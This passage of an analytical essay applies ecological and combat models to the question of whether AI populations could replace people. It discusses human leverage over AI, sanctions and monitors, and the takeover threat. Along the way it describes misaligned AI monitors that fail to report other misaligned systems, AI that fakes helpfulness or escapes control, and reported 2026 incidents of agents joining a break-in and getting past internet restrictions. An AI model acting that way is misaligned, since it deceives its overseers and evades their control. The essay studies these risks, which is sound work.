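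They then put 20 Australian meat ants in plastic containers with up to 200 Argentine ants, which are much smaller and always lose one-on-one. Some containers had bare floors, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, as the theory predicts.

This controlled experiment is good evidence that open ground favours numbers, but it doesn't establish that a group's fighting strength rises with the square of its numbers. The effect may also differ between species. In *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, an experiment with fire ants, confining the fight to tunnels did not significantly change deaths in colonies with many small workers.

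Lymbery and colleagues suggest that their result could help explain how invasive ants replace native species. Invasive ants tend to be small and numerous, and they do especially well where people have cleared away undergrowth and debris. Putting natural debris back might help larger native species resist them.

### What the equations leave out

Lanchester's basic equations describe two isolated forces that receive no reinforcements and whose fighting effectiveness stays constant. In these equations, the fight continues until one side has nobody left, whereas most armies surrender or retreat long before that. If the smaller side in the earlier example gives up after losing 30% of its 1,000 fighters, the larger side has lost only 132 of its 2,000. Military defeat is therefore very different from the disappearance of a population, since 700 of the smaller side's fighters are still alive, along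 with everyone who wasn't fighting.

Supply can matter more than numbers, because even a large army soon stops inflicting losses without fuel or ammunition. Surprise also changes the result, because one side suffers losses before it can respond. *Lanchester Models* (2020) reviews versions of the models for insurgencies, in which one side often knows much more than the other about where its enemy is.

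Large groups are also harder to command. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews conflicts between animal groups and finds that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and spread-out groups are less likely to win. AI instances might coordinate better than monkeys or soldiers, but they would still need working communications.

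### What copying adds

Engel's equations already include reinforcements, which greatly affect the length of the battle and the number of casualties. About 21,000 of the 73,000 Americans who landed on Iwo Jima were out of action by the end of the 36 days. If the 19,000 who landed later had never arrived, Engel's loss rates imply that the United States would still have won, but only after 62 days and with about 31,000 casualties.

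Copying could make reinforcement continuous. Suppose A and B have equally good fighters, each of whom puts k opponents out of action per day, and A gains R new fighters per day. Under the square law, A wins if

A₀ + R/k > B₀.

If k is 0.1, adding one fighter a day helps an army as much as starting with ten more. Without reinforcements, an army of 500 would lose to 1,000 equally effective fighters, 866 of whom would survive. If the smaller army gains 60 fighters a day, it wins in about 25 days, despite losing more than 1,300 fighters.

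*A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts* models groups that keep recruiting. In some cases, one side is certain to win whatever the starting numbers, because it can maintain a much larger army. This resembles the Lotka–Volterra model, in which carrying capacity can matter more than starting numbers.

AI can replace lost skill faster than humans can. A new pilot needs years of training, while a new AI instance has all the skills of the one it replaces. Destroying a machine that runs an AI model doesn't destroy the model if another machine has a copy.

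However, an AI instance counts as a fighter in these equations only through the equipment or access it controls. If a side has 1,000 vehicles and a million AI instances, A is at most 1,000. R is then the number of new vehicles per day, which depends on factories, materials and energy. Making more copies of the software doesn't raise it. Additional instances could still help by planning better, but under the square law, making each vehicle 20% more effective helps only as much as adding about 10% more vehicles.

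When AI instances run on other people's equipment, the owners may be able to cut off their access. Lanchester's equations assume that fighters drop out one by one, but a changed password or a power cut can stop thousands of AI instances at once. Copies of the same model also share the same flaws, so a countermeasure that works against one may work against all.

The equations also require two clearly separate sides. If every army used AI, a war would still be between groups of people, and its outcome would not show whether AI was replacing humans. If an AI population fought people in general, it would be fighting the workers who now run the power plants and chip factories it needs, and the equations have no term for that dependence.

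## Populations that depend on each other

Bees feed on the nectar of flowering plants and carry their pollen, so both populations do better together than apart. Ecologists call this mutualism. AI and people have a similar relationship at present, since people build the chips and power plants that AI runs on, and many people find AI useful. A parasite gains from its host while harming it. The Lotka–Volterra equations can describe both relationships if some of their signs change.

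### Mutualism and its limits

In the competition model, each member of B takes up some of A's room. Suppose that it creates room for A instead, and that A does the same for B:

dA/dt = r_A × A × (1 − (A − β_AB × B)/K_A)

dB/dt = r_B × B × (1 − (B − β_BA × A)/K_B).

Here β_AB is the number of places that each member of B adds for A, and β_BA is the number that each member of A adds for B. If both carrying capacities are 1,000 and both β values are 0.5, each population settles at 2,000, twice the size it would reach alone. If both values are 0.9, each settles at 10,000. If both are 1 or more, both populations grow without limit, because each new member of either one makes room for at least one more member of the other. If both values are 1.1 and r is 0.02 per year, two populations that start at 1,000 each become infinitely large in about 120 years.

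*Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021) traces this model to Gause and Witt, who published it in 1935 and already knew that the infinite populations it can predict made no sense. The ecologist Robert May later called this result a "silly solution".

In reality the benefits level off. A bee can visit only so many flowers a day, and a plant whose flowers all have pollen gains nothing from more bees. Suppose B can add at most 2,000 places for A, and adds half of that when it has 1,000 members:

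places added = 2,000 × B/(1,000 + B).

If A helps B in the same way, both populations settle at about 2,400. The first few members of B still add two places each, but later members add less and less. In the original model, adding two places each would cause endless growth.

Some partners can't live without each other, and ecologists call them obligate mutualists. Suppose A's growth rate per member and year is

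0.14 × B/(400 + B) − 0.02 − 0.00008 × A,

and B's is the same with A and B swapped. Without its partner, each population shrinks by at least 2% a year. If both start with the same number of members, they settle at 1,000 each as long as they start above 100. Below 100, neither can support the other, and both die out. A disaster that cut both from 1,000 to 90 would therefore eliminate them, even if it did no lasting damage to their environment.

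Hale and Valdovinos reviewed about 90 years of models of two populations that benefit each other. In most of the models, the populations coexist stably at high numbers, but a partner that can't survive alone dies out if numbers fall below a threshold. This pattern depends little on why the benefits level off. The review compared the models with each other and did not test them against real populations.

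AI can't currently maintain itself without people, but people can live without AI. If people came to need AI to grow and deliver their food, both populations would have a threshold.

### Parasites that need their hosts alive

The competition model can describe parasitism if the sign of one of its two interaction terms is changed, so that the parasite still harms the host but the host helps the parasite. Suppose the host, A, could reach 1,000 members alone, and the parasite, B, a fungus that can also live in the soil, could reach 100. Each member of B reduces the number of A that can be supported by 0.5, and each member of A increases the number of B that can be supported by 0.4. A then settles at about 790 members and B at about 420.

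How much harm a parasite does depends partly on how it spreads. Suppose a host with a mild parasite has three surviving offspring, 90% of whom inherit the parasite. The parasite multiplies by 2.7 per host generation. A harsher variant that cuts the number of surviving offspring to two multiplies by only 1.8, so its share of the parasite population shrinks.

This changes if the parasite can also infect unrelated hosts. If the mild variant infects 0.5 of them per generation and the harsher one, which makes more copies of itself, infects 2, their growth factors are 3.2 and 3.8, so the harsher variant now replaces the mild one. The same arithmetic applies to a religious group that grows through both children and converts.

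A parasite that spreads only by inheritance also has to compete with uninfected families. If those families have 3.1 offspring each, even the mild parasite gradually disappears, unless it does its host some good. One exception is *Wolbachia*, bacteria that pass from mothers to their offspring. In some insects they kill the sons, which can't pass them on, and this leaves more food for the daughters.

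In 1993 the biologist Allen Herre compared the nematode worms that infect different species of fig wasp in Panama. The worms did little harm in species where usually only one wasp lays eggs in each fig, which leaves the worms only her offspring to infect. They did more harm where several wasps often share a fig. This fits the theory, although the species may also have differed in other ways.

### Sanctions and breakdown

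Partners that don't inherit each other need another way to prevent cheating. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in their roots and feed them sugar. In return, the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. This takes energy, so bacteria that took the sugar without converting nitrogen should multiply faster.

In 2003 Kiers and colleagues forced rhizobia to cheat by surrounding soybean roots with an atmosphere that contained no nitrogen. These bacteria reproduced only about half as much as those that could fix nitrogen for the plant. The plants seemed to be giving them less oxygen. Mohseni draws the general lesson that sanctions need leverage, the ability to withhold something the partner needs.

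Partners can also leave. Sachs and Simms (2006) looked at the evolutionary family trees of mutualists to see how these relationships had ended. Partners went back to living on their own more often than they turned into parasites. Theorists had mostly worried about the shift to parasitism, which seemed to be fairly rare.

Mohseni's extreme example is mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy and descend from bacteria that moved into other cells more than a billion years ago. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Even a very old partnership can therefore end when one side gets a substitute for what the other provided.

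### Why selection might favour helpful AI

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could keep AI helpful even if helping slows its replication. For that to happen, helpful lineages need an advantage that unhelpful ones don't share. If helping makes people richer and richer people run more AI, every lineage benefits, including those that never helped, so the helpful ones still fall behind.

In Lo and Zhao's model, this advantage comes from failures that hit a whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in the weights that all its instances share. People then decide which instances to restore. Suppose that in a normal generation, instances that help nobody double in number, while those that help people multiply by 1.8. After a failure, people restore every helpful instance and no others. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out.

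Helping reduces a lineage's losses in a failure but slows its growth in normal generations, so too much helping can leave the lineage smaller. A lineage in which half of the instances help multiplies by 1.9 in normal generations and loses half its instances in a failure. After 20 generations with one failure, it is still 1.4 times the size of a lineage in which every instance helps.

Let p be the chance of a shared failure per AI generation, and c the fraction of normal growth that helping costs. People restore a helpful instance with probability a and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − a. Let h be the AI's own capacity to recover from a failure, divided by people's capacity to restore it. If people offer only restoration, selection favours a helpful share of

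p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − a)/(2a − 1) − (1 − p) × h/(2a − 1),

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. This holds for any a above one half.

Lo and Zhao call the three terms the hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge, p/c, is the insurance value of helping. Leakage is what unhelpful instances gain when people restore them by mistake. Substitution reflects how the AI's ability to recover by itself makes human help less valuable. The table uses p = 0.05, c = 0.1 and a = 0.95.

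| AI's own recovery capacity, relative to people's (h) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0 |

In this example, selection stops favouring any help once AI can recover 42% as well by itself as it can with people's help. Even if AI can't recover by itself at all, helping disappears if people judge correctly less than 74% of the time.

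People could do much better by also rewarding helpful instances in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what instances lose by helping, selection favours lineages that always help. This arrangement may be closer to today's market, where customers pay for AI systems because the systems are useful.

### How much help people need

Even if selection favours some help, it may not be enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful instances raise human population growth and unhelpful ones lower it. Let b be the benefit, d the harm, g the human growth rate without AI, and E the greatest influence that AI can have on human growth as it comes to outnumber people. The helpful share must then exceed

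(d − g/E)/(b + d).

If E has no limit and an unhelpful instance does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, people need more than one third of instances to be helpful. In the table, the share that selection favours is just high enough when h = 0.1. When h = 0.2, selection still favours some help, but the human population eventually shrinks towards zero if AI can outgrow people without their help.

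The favoured share can also fall over time. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, doubling the AI population doubles h. People may also leave it to others to check which instances are helpful, because checking takes effort and everybody gets the benefits.

In some of the simulations, people's capacity to restore AI grows with the human population, and AI can also partly recover by itself. People need a helpful share of 0.32, and two runs start from the same state with a share below that. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slow AI down. The human population keeps growing, which makes human restoration more valuable, and by the fourth generation the helpful share is high enough for the population to grow indefinitely. In the other run, only one failure occurs. AI becomes abundant before the helpful share has risen enough, and the human population declines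 towards zero.

In 52% of 1,000 runs with the same starting point, people reached the safe level within ten human generations. The runs differed only by chance. The inputs are again illustrative, so the figure is not an estimate of humanity's prospects.

In this model, AI that can't recover from failures without people can't drive the human population to zero, as long as its effect on human growth is limited. When there are fewer people, they can restore less of the AI population, so each failure shrinks it further. Its harmful effect then weakens and the human population recovers. In the simulation, the two populations rise and fall repeatedly. But the proof doesn't rule out the human population becoming very small in between, and a real population of a few hundred people could die out by chance.

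Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no rewards and AI that couldn't recover alone. The favoured share was high enough in only 2.4% of these combinations. With a reward equal to 20% of an instance's normal growth, this rose to 36.4%. When they instead made the ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and human needs all more favourable, the figure was 99.7%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on quantities that nobody has measured.

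People could also punish unhelpful AI by restricting how much it replicates. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping control by 20%, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Helpful instances then do best only if the penalty is between 12% and 56% of an instance's replication. Openly unhelpful instances do better if the penalty is weaker, and fakes do better if it is stronger, because mistaken penalties then hurt genuinely helpful instances too much. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, similarly finds in simulations of another model that too little and too much governance can both lead to bad outcomes.

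Lo and Zhao acknowledge several limitations. The insurance argument assumes that instances of one lineage act independently. If all instances did the same thing in each generation, a lineage couldn't mix helpful and unhelpful behaviour, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. Most of the results also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to what selection favours, although this could take many human generations. The effects on human population growth are assumed rather than derived from an economic model. The model also leaves out AI systems that anticipate selection and act strategically. Lo and Zhao therefore regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

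### Whether people keep their leverage

Mohseni is more pessimistic about mutualism between humans and AI. His argument has four premises:

1. The relationship is mutualistic only while people are better off than they were before AI.
2. People are better off only if they have enough leverage over AI, or if AI cares enough about them.
3. People lose their leverage as AI becomes more capable.
4. AI continues to care enough only if people or other monitors reliably penalise variants that don't.

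He concludes that as AI becomes more capable, mutualism can't replace alignment. He uses "alignment" to mean how much weight AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goals.

The opening premise is a definition that requires more than survival. People could lose a third of their income to AI while their population kept growing. The end of mutualism in Mohseni's sense is therefore different from a loss of share or a decline in numbers, though it could lead to a decline.

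Mohseni derives the claim about leverage from a model in which people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before only if

share of resources people need < fraction of AI's output that depends on people + fraction people could destroy.

The share people need is whatever makes them as well off as they were before AI. If they need 20% and AI would lose 30% of its output without them, a deal can benefit both sides. If AI would lose only 5%, a deal requires that people also be able to destroy more than 15% of its output. That deal would not be mutualism, because AI would do better without people.

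AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. If AI becomes ten times as productive, its output with people and its output without them both grow tenfold. The conclusion therefore depends on the third premise, which Mohseni assumes without proof.

AI could be far better than people at almost everything and still depend on them, because its dependence is determined by the input that is hardest to replace. If robots could do 99 of the 100 jobs needed to make chips, production would still stop without people to do the last one. But existing chips would keep working for years, which might be long enough to automate that job.

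People's ability to inflict losses on AI needn't shrink either. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything AI does there, however productive it is. Mohseni reasons that a given amount of damage matters less to a more productive AI, which is true of a fixed loss, such as one destroyed warehouse, but not of a power cut. People lose this leverage when AI controls its own power supply or has copies running elsewhere. They could also lose it by relying on AI so much that turning it off would do them too much harm.

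Some people may lose their leverage long before others. In Mohseni's model, if AI can get the same input from several groups, those groups undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Ordinary workers could end up in this position while AI still needed labour. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could stay well off until AI was almost independent.

The third premise is therefore plausible for a world in which robots run the whole supply chain and AI controls its own energy. But capable AI is not enough to bring about that world, because people would also have to give up control or lose it.

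If people did lose all leverage, they would have to rely on AI caring about them. In Mohseni's model, alignment is a number between 0, for an AI that cares only about its own goals, and 1, for one that cares only about human welfare. Suppose people need 20% of resources. With the model's formula and units for human welfare, alignment must be at least 0.24 if AI can produce one unit of what it wants from all the resources, and at least 0.97 if it can produce 100. These figures assume that AI always wants more and that people don't become more productive too. If people's productivity rises as fast as AI's, or if AI eventually has enough, alignment doesn't have to be near-perfect.

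The last premise is about sanctions like those soybeans impose. Suppose aligned AI variants leave 20% of resources to people and misaligned ones keep everything. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones spread unless their expected penalty is more than 20%. Monitors who catch half of the misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught impose an expected penalty of 25%, which is enough. If they catch only 30%, the expected penalty falls to 15%, and the misaligned variants take over.

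Using AI systems as monitors adds a danger, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned systems. In this example, aligned variants win if less than 20% of the population starts out misaligned, and lose if more does.

Mohseni also counts it as a sanction when customers abandon a variant that gives them less. His premise therefore allows for the domestication of AI discussed earlier, but this sanction works only while customers have an alternative.

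### Trade, rights and an AI that needs nothing

People might give up control without anybody intending it, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment. As Mohseni summarises their argument, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thinking. If AI does that work, this reason disappears, even if no AI system disobeys an order.

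Lo and Zhao describe a related process in which people stop maintaining skills that don't depend on AI. In their model, people who keep these skills have fewer children in normal times, but only they can raise children when AI fails. The share of people who keep the skills equals the chance of such a failure per human generation divided by the fraction by which keeping them reduces reproduction. If that reduction is 30% and the chance of failure is 10%, a third of people keep the skills. If AI becomes more reliable and the chance falls to 1%, only 3% do. People would then find it harder to control AI because it rarely failed. The model's assumption that no one else has children during a failure is extreme, and less severe failures would preserve even fewer skills.

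The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would gain more from continued trade than from conflict. Suppose trade with people is worth $5 billion a year to an AI system that discounts the future by 5% a year. All future trade is then worth about $100 billion to the system today, so it would lose by ending trade to seize $60 billion of human property. If trade falls to $2 billion a year, all future trade is worth $40 billion, and the system would gain by seizing the property.

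The proposal is therefore most useful while AI still needs people. Mohseni says that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which might not need people or risk anything by attacking them. Laws could still protect people if someone enforced them, but if the enforcer were another AI system, people's safety would depend on how much that system cared about them.

Matthew Barnett argues instead that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If its goals are limited and people want only a modest standard of living, providing it would take few resources compared with a fight. Under Lo and Zhao's formula, people also survive without help from any AI if d is less than g/E, because the required helpful share is then below zero.

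Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. He disagrees with Barnett about whether that is likely, since AI could harm people even without hostility, by outbidding them for land and energy.

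## Assumptions that can make replacement look inevitable

Most of the competition models assume that each population's effect on the other never changes, that both live in one closed and uniform place, that the losing population doesn't adapt, and that nobody else interferes. Under these conditions, a small advantage can be enough for complete replacement. If one of the conditions fails, replacement may slow, stop or reverse, or it may come sooner than the model predicts.

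### Coefficients that change

In the earlier example of slow exclusion, B shrank by 0.2% a year because A's effect on B was 1.1. If that effect fell to 0.9 before B was gone, B would recover and the two populations would settle at about 526 each, compared with the 1,000 that either could reach alone.

B can survive even if A's effect on it, α_BA, is sometimes above 1. While A fills the environment and B is rare, B's annual growth rate is 0.02 × (1 − α_BA). If α_BA is 1.1 in half of all years and 0.85 in the other half, B grows by 0.05% a year on average. A researcher who measured α_BA only in a year when it was 1.1 would wrongly predict extinction.

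Constant coefficients can also make a competitor look less harmful than it is. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, report that native ferns in Australia decline once the introduced shrub *Lantana camara* covers about 30% of the ground, while native herbs and vines decline only once it covers nearly 80%. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the thousandth invader does as much harm as the first, so a model fitted to the early stages of such an invasion would underestimate the later damage. Similarly, AI might hardly affect the price of farmland until developers run out of desert land for solar panels.

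### The record of introduced species

People have moved thousands of species to places where similar species already lived. If small advantages usually led to replacement, competition from these newcomers should have wiped out many native species.

Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss and with interactions such as predation. Sax and Gaines (2008) made a similar point about islands. New Zealand had about 2,000 introduced plant species growing wild, roughly as many as its native species, but had lost only three native plant species.

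Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, examined 981 animals and plants that are extinct or survive only in captivity or cultivation. Introduced species were the sole cause in 9% of cases. About half of these involved molluscs, largely because of the rosy wolfsnail, a predator that people brought to Pacific islands to control another snail. The wolfsnail wiped out 51 native snail species in less than ten years. IPBES's *Media Release*, from an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, gives a higher figure of 16%. These percentages depend heavily on how researchers classify causes. Peh and Bird mention a reanalysis that raised one estimate of the share of extinctions linked to introduced species from 2% to 25%. But they note that far fewer extinctions are recorded from competition than from predation.

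The main reply is that competition may need more time to cause extinctions. There is an extinction debt when species are certain to die out under present conditions but haven't yet. *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (Gilbert and Levine, 2013) studied Californian grasslands, where native plants often survive in patches that don't suit the invaders. The invaders reduce the natives' seed production and make it harder for the natives to spread between patches. Gilbert and Levine estimate that extinction can take hundreds of years.

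A simple model of patches shows why it can take so long. Suppose a native plant disappears from a fraction m = 0.1 of its patches each year, and would colonise c = 0.4 new patches per occupied patch per year if every other patch were suitable and empty. If invaders leave only a fraction h of all patches suitable, the plant settles at a fraction

h − m/c

of all patches, or zero if the result is negative. Without invaders it occupies 75% of patches, and with h = 0.4 it occupies 15%. With h = 0.24 it dies out, although almost a quarter of the patches still suit it. In the last stage it declines by only about 0.4% a year, which means that it takes about 170 years to halve.

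Field evidence shows that damage can build up over time. *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined 775 studies and found that invasive plants reduce native plant diversity more the longer they have been present. Downey and Richardson mention a site in New Zealand where 24% of the native plant species had disappeared 26 years into an invasion by a climbing vine. But these losses are local, and they would occur whether the natives were on their way to extinction or only retreating to permanent refuges.

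Peh and Bird therefore leave open whether extinction through competition is rare or merely slow. Short-lived species could help settle this, because any extinction debt should come due sooner for them. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* reports an extinction debt among long-lived plants in 147 European grasslands about 40 years after habitat loss, but none among short-lived butterflies. If short-lived natives also survive centuries of competition with invaders, delay will become a less convincing explanation for their survival.

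Past invasions may also be a poor guide to future ones. In *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018) point out that people now introduce species repeatedly and in large numbers, often without their natural enemies. A weaker competitor can normally survive by reaching empty patches first. It loses this protection if the newcomer both competes better and spreads faster, as an AI lineage might.

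### Red and grey squirrels

The replacement of red squirrels by grey ones in Britain and Ireland looks like a textbook case of competitive exclusion. People introduced grey squirrels from North America in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The greys spread through most of England and Wales and much of Ireland, and the reds disappeared from most places where greys settled.

In 1989 Akira Okubo and colleagues modelled the replacement of red squirrels by grey squirrels by adding diffusion to the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. They put the growth rate at 0.82 per year for greys and 0.61 for reds. With a diffusion coefficient of 17.9 km² per year for greys, the speed formula 2√(rD) gives 7.7 km a year, in line with an estimate of how fast greys had spread. This speed depends mostly on how greys multiply and move, so it would be much the same if the reds were dying of something other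 than competition.

Grey squirrels carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes them ill but usually kills red squirrels. In 2003 Tompkins and colleagues found that competition alone was too slow to explain how quickly reds had vanished from Norfolk. Modelling cited in *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* suggests that greys replace reds up to 25 times faster when they carry the virus. Chantrey, Dale and colleagues (2014) studied an outbreak directly in *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox*, because much of the earlier evidence was indirect or theoretical.

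Competition still matters. According to *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks*, red squirrels also decline where grey squirrels compete with them for food, and squirrelpox virus is absent from mainland Europe. But in Italy greys pass on a parasitic worm that lowers the reds' survival, so Italy doesn't show the effect of competition alone either.

People had almost eliminated the pine marten, a predator related to the weasel, from Britain and Ireland before grey squirrels spread, but it began to recover after gaining legal protection in the 1970s and 1980s. Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, put 223 feeding boxes in Scottish woods and collected hair from visiting animals on sticky strips. They used DNA from the hair to identify 42 martens and estimate how intensively martens used each area. Grey squirrels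 were much less likely to live in areas that martens used more, while red squirrels were more likely to live there.

This survey lasted only five months in most areas, so it compared places rather than following change over time. Surveys in Ireland did track change. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape-scale biological control* (Twining, Lawton and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 2007 and 2019 the pine marten's range there tripled, the red squirrel's grew by 52%, and the grey squirrel's shrank by 41%. Greys disappeared from 85% of the 10-kilometre squares they had shared with martens in 2007. These figures measure range rather than numbers of animals, but the timing and the Scottish results both suggest that martens reversed the replacement.

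A probable reason is that greys evolved without martens and are easier for them to catch. *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system* analyses prey species that share a predator but don't otherwise compete. Species that die out have a lower r/b than those that survive, where r is the prey's growth rate and b measures how readily the predator catches it. With Okubo's growth rates, greys would be more vulnerable than reds if martens caught them more than about 1.3 times as readily. A model that contains only squirrels doesn't include b.

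The recovery has limits. *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions* finds that martens suppress greys everywhere but make red squirrels less likely to occur in commercial conifer plantations. Rivals also don't cause every decline. Red squirrels almost died out in Scotland in the 18th century, before any greys arrived, and *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* lists the destruction of woodland, a colder climate and possibly disease as causes.

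### Adapting before it is too late

A declining population can sometimes evolve fast enough to survive, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. It has to adapt before it becomes too small to recover.

Suppose a population of N members shrinks by a fraction d per generation. Before it disappears, it produces about N/d offspring in total. If a fraction U of them carry a mutation that lets their line grow by a fraction g per generation, Haldane's rule gives each such mutant a chance of about 2g of surviving. The chance of rescue is then

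1 − e^(−2gUN/d).

Suppose a population has 100,000 members, d = 1%, g = 2% and one such mutation per million births. About ten mutants appear, and the chance of rescue is 33%. If the population shrinks by 10% per generation instead, the chance falls to 4%. If it starts with a million members and shrinks by 1%, the chance is 98%.

In 1965 David Pimentel and colleagues reported an experiment in which the losing competitor seems to have rescued itself in this way. They kept houseflies and blowflies in a cage with 16 connected compartments. Houseflies were far more common at first, and the blowflies nearly died out. The blowflies then recovered, and after about 65 weeks the houseflies were gone. Blowflies from the cage also beat wild houseflies in separate tests, which suggests that they had evolved. While blowflies were rare, houseflies competed mostly with each other but blowflies competed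 mostly with houseflies, so selection favoured blowflies that could cope with houseflies.

Genetic change would be far too slow to rescue people from a competitor that changes every few months. People can adapt much faster by changing laws, habits and technology, but AI systems also adapt, so including adaptation in a model doesn't automatically favour the losing side. Lo and Zhao connect human control of AI to evolutionary rescue, and urge people to set up reliable ways of evaluating and rewarding AI while they can still shape its evolution.

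### Newcomers that failed to spread

Researchers usually model replacements that happened. Newcomers that failed get much less attention, so replacement looks more likely than it is.

Introduced species again show the difference. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* counts more than 37,000 species established outside their native range, of which just over 3,500 have documented harmful effects. Only about 6% of introduced plants and 14% of introduced vertebrates are known to be invasive. Some of the others may do harm that nobody has studied. But these figures also leave out species that arrived and died out, often unrecorded.

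Suppose 100 new technologies each reach 2% of a market, and 20 of them go on to replace the old technology. An economist who studies only those 20 may find that an S-shaped curve fits every one, but the next technology to reach 2% has only a 20% chance of taking over.

Neanderthals also outlasted at least one group of modern humans, who lived in the Levant about 100,000 years ago, before Neanderthals occupied the region. A model fitted only to the final replacement leaves out this earlier failure. To judge how likely AI is to replace people, we would likewise need to compare it with all rivals that had a similar early advantage, including those that failed.

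### Limits that people set on AI

Unlike the growth rate of bacteria in the wild, the growth rate of an AI population is partly a human decision. In 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after about 700 of its AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause, which also covered running its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the release of a new model planned for October.

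A training pause makes AI generations longer, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the AI population, because a company can use the same chips to run existing models. Limits on electricity affect the population more directly. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, large data centres that connect to the grid after that year must have equipment that lets operators cut them off in an emergency. Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centres must provide generators or batteries able to match their own demand. These protect other users of the grid, but they also make the data centres harder to switch off from outside.

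Competition weakens such limits. Suppose two companies run equally large AI populations that both double every year. If one company slows to 20% growth a year, the total AI population after five years is 54% of what it would otherwise have been. This is a delay of only 11 months, because the faster company soon accounts for most of the total. If both companies slow to 20%, the total is only 8% of what it would have been. The 11-month delay would be even shorter if the faster company took over the other's customers.

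Human decisions affect how fast AI grows, but it is hard for one company or country to slow down alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Governments could impose the same limit on every company in their country, but they face a similar problem with rival countries.

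### Dangers the models leave out

Other simplifications make a declining population look safer than it is. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a population can always recover from a handful of members once conditions improve. A small real population can die out by chance or because too few mates or helpers remain.

Modern societies may have much higher thresholds, because many of their costs don't shrink with the population. Suppose a region's power grid, water supply and hospitals cost $20 billion a year however many people live there. That is $2,000 each for ten million people but $20,000 each for one million, which may be more than they can pay. If services then fail and more people leave or die, the cost per person rises further, which drives more decline. Nobody knows where this threshold is for a whole country, or for the world.

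A third party can also harm the weaker side. Twining and colleagues describe how water voles in Scotland survive only far from places with many rabbits, because the rabbits support American mink, which also eat the voles. A model of only voles and rabbits would omit the mink, the main danger to the voles. Similarly, AI could endanger people without competing with them if it strengthened a government or armed group that attacked them. As with squirrelpox, a disease that killed people but left AI running could shift the balance between them much faster than competition for land or energy.

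Threats can also combine. In Peh and Bird's data, introduced species were one of several causes of 13% of extinctions and the only cause of 9%. Hunting, logging and farming were common additional causes. Suppose a population that would otherwise grow by 1% a year faces higher food prices, a new disease and falling fertility, each of which lowers its growth rate by 0.4 percentage points. It would keep growing with any one or two of these threats, but with all three it would shrink by 0.2% a year.
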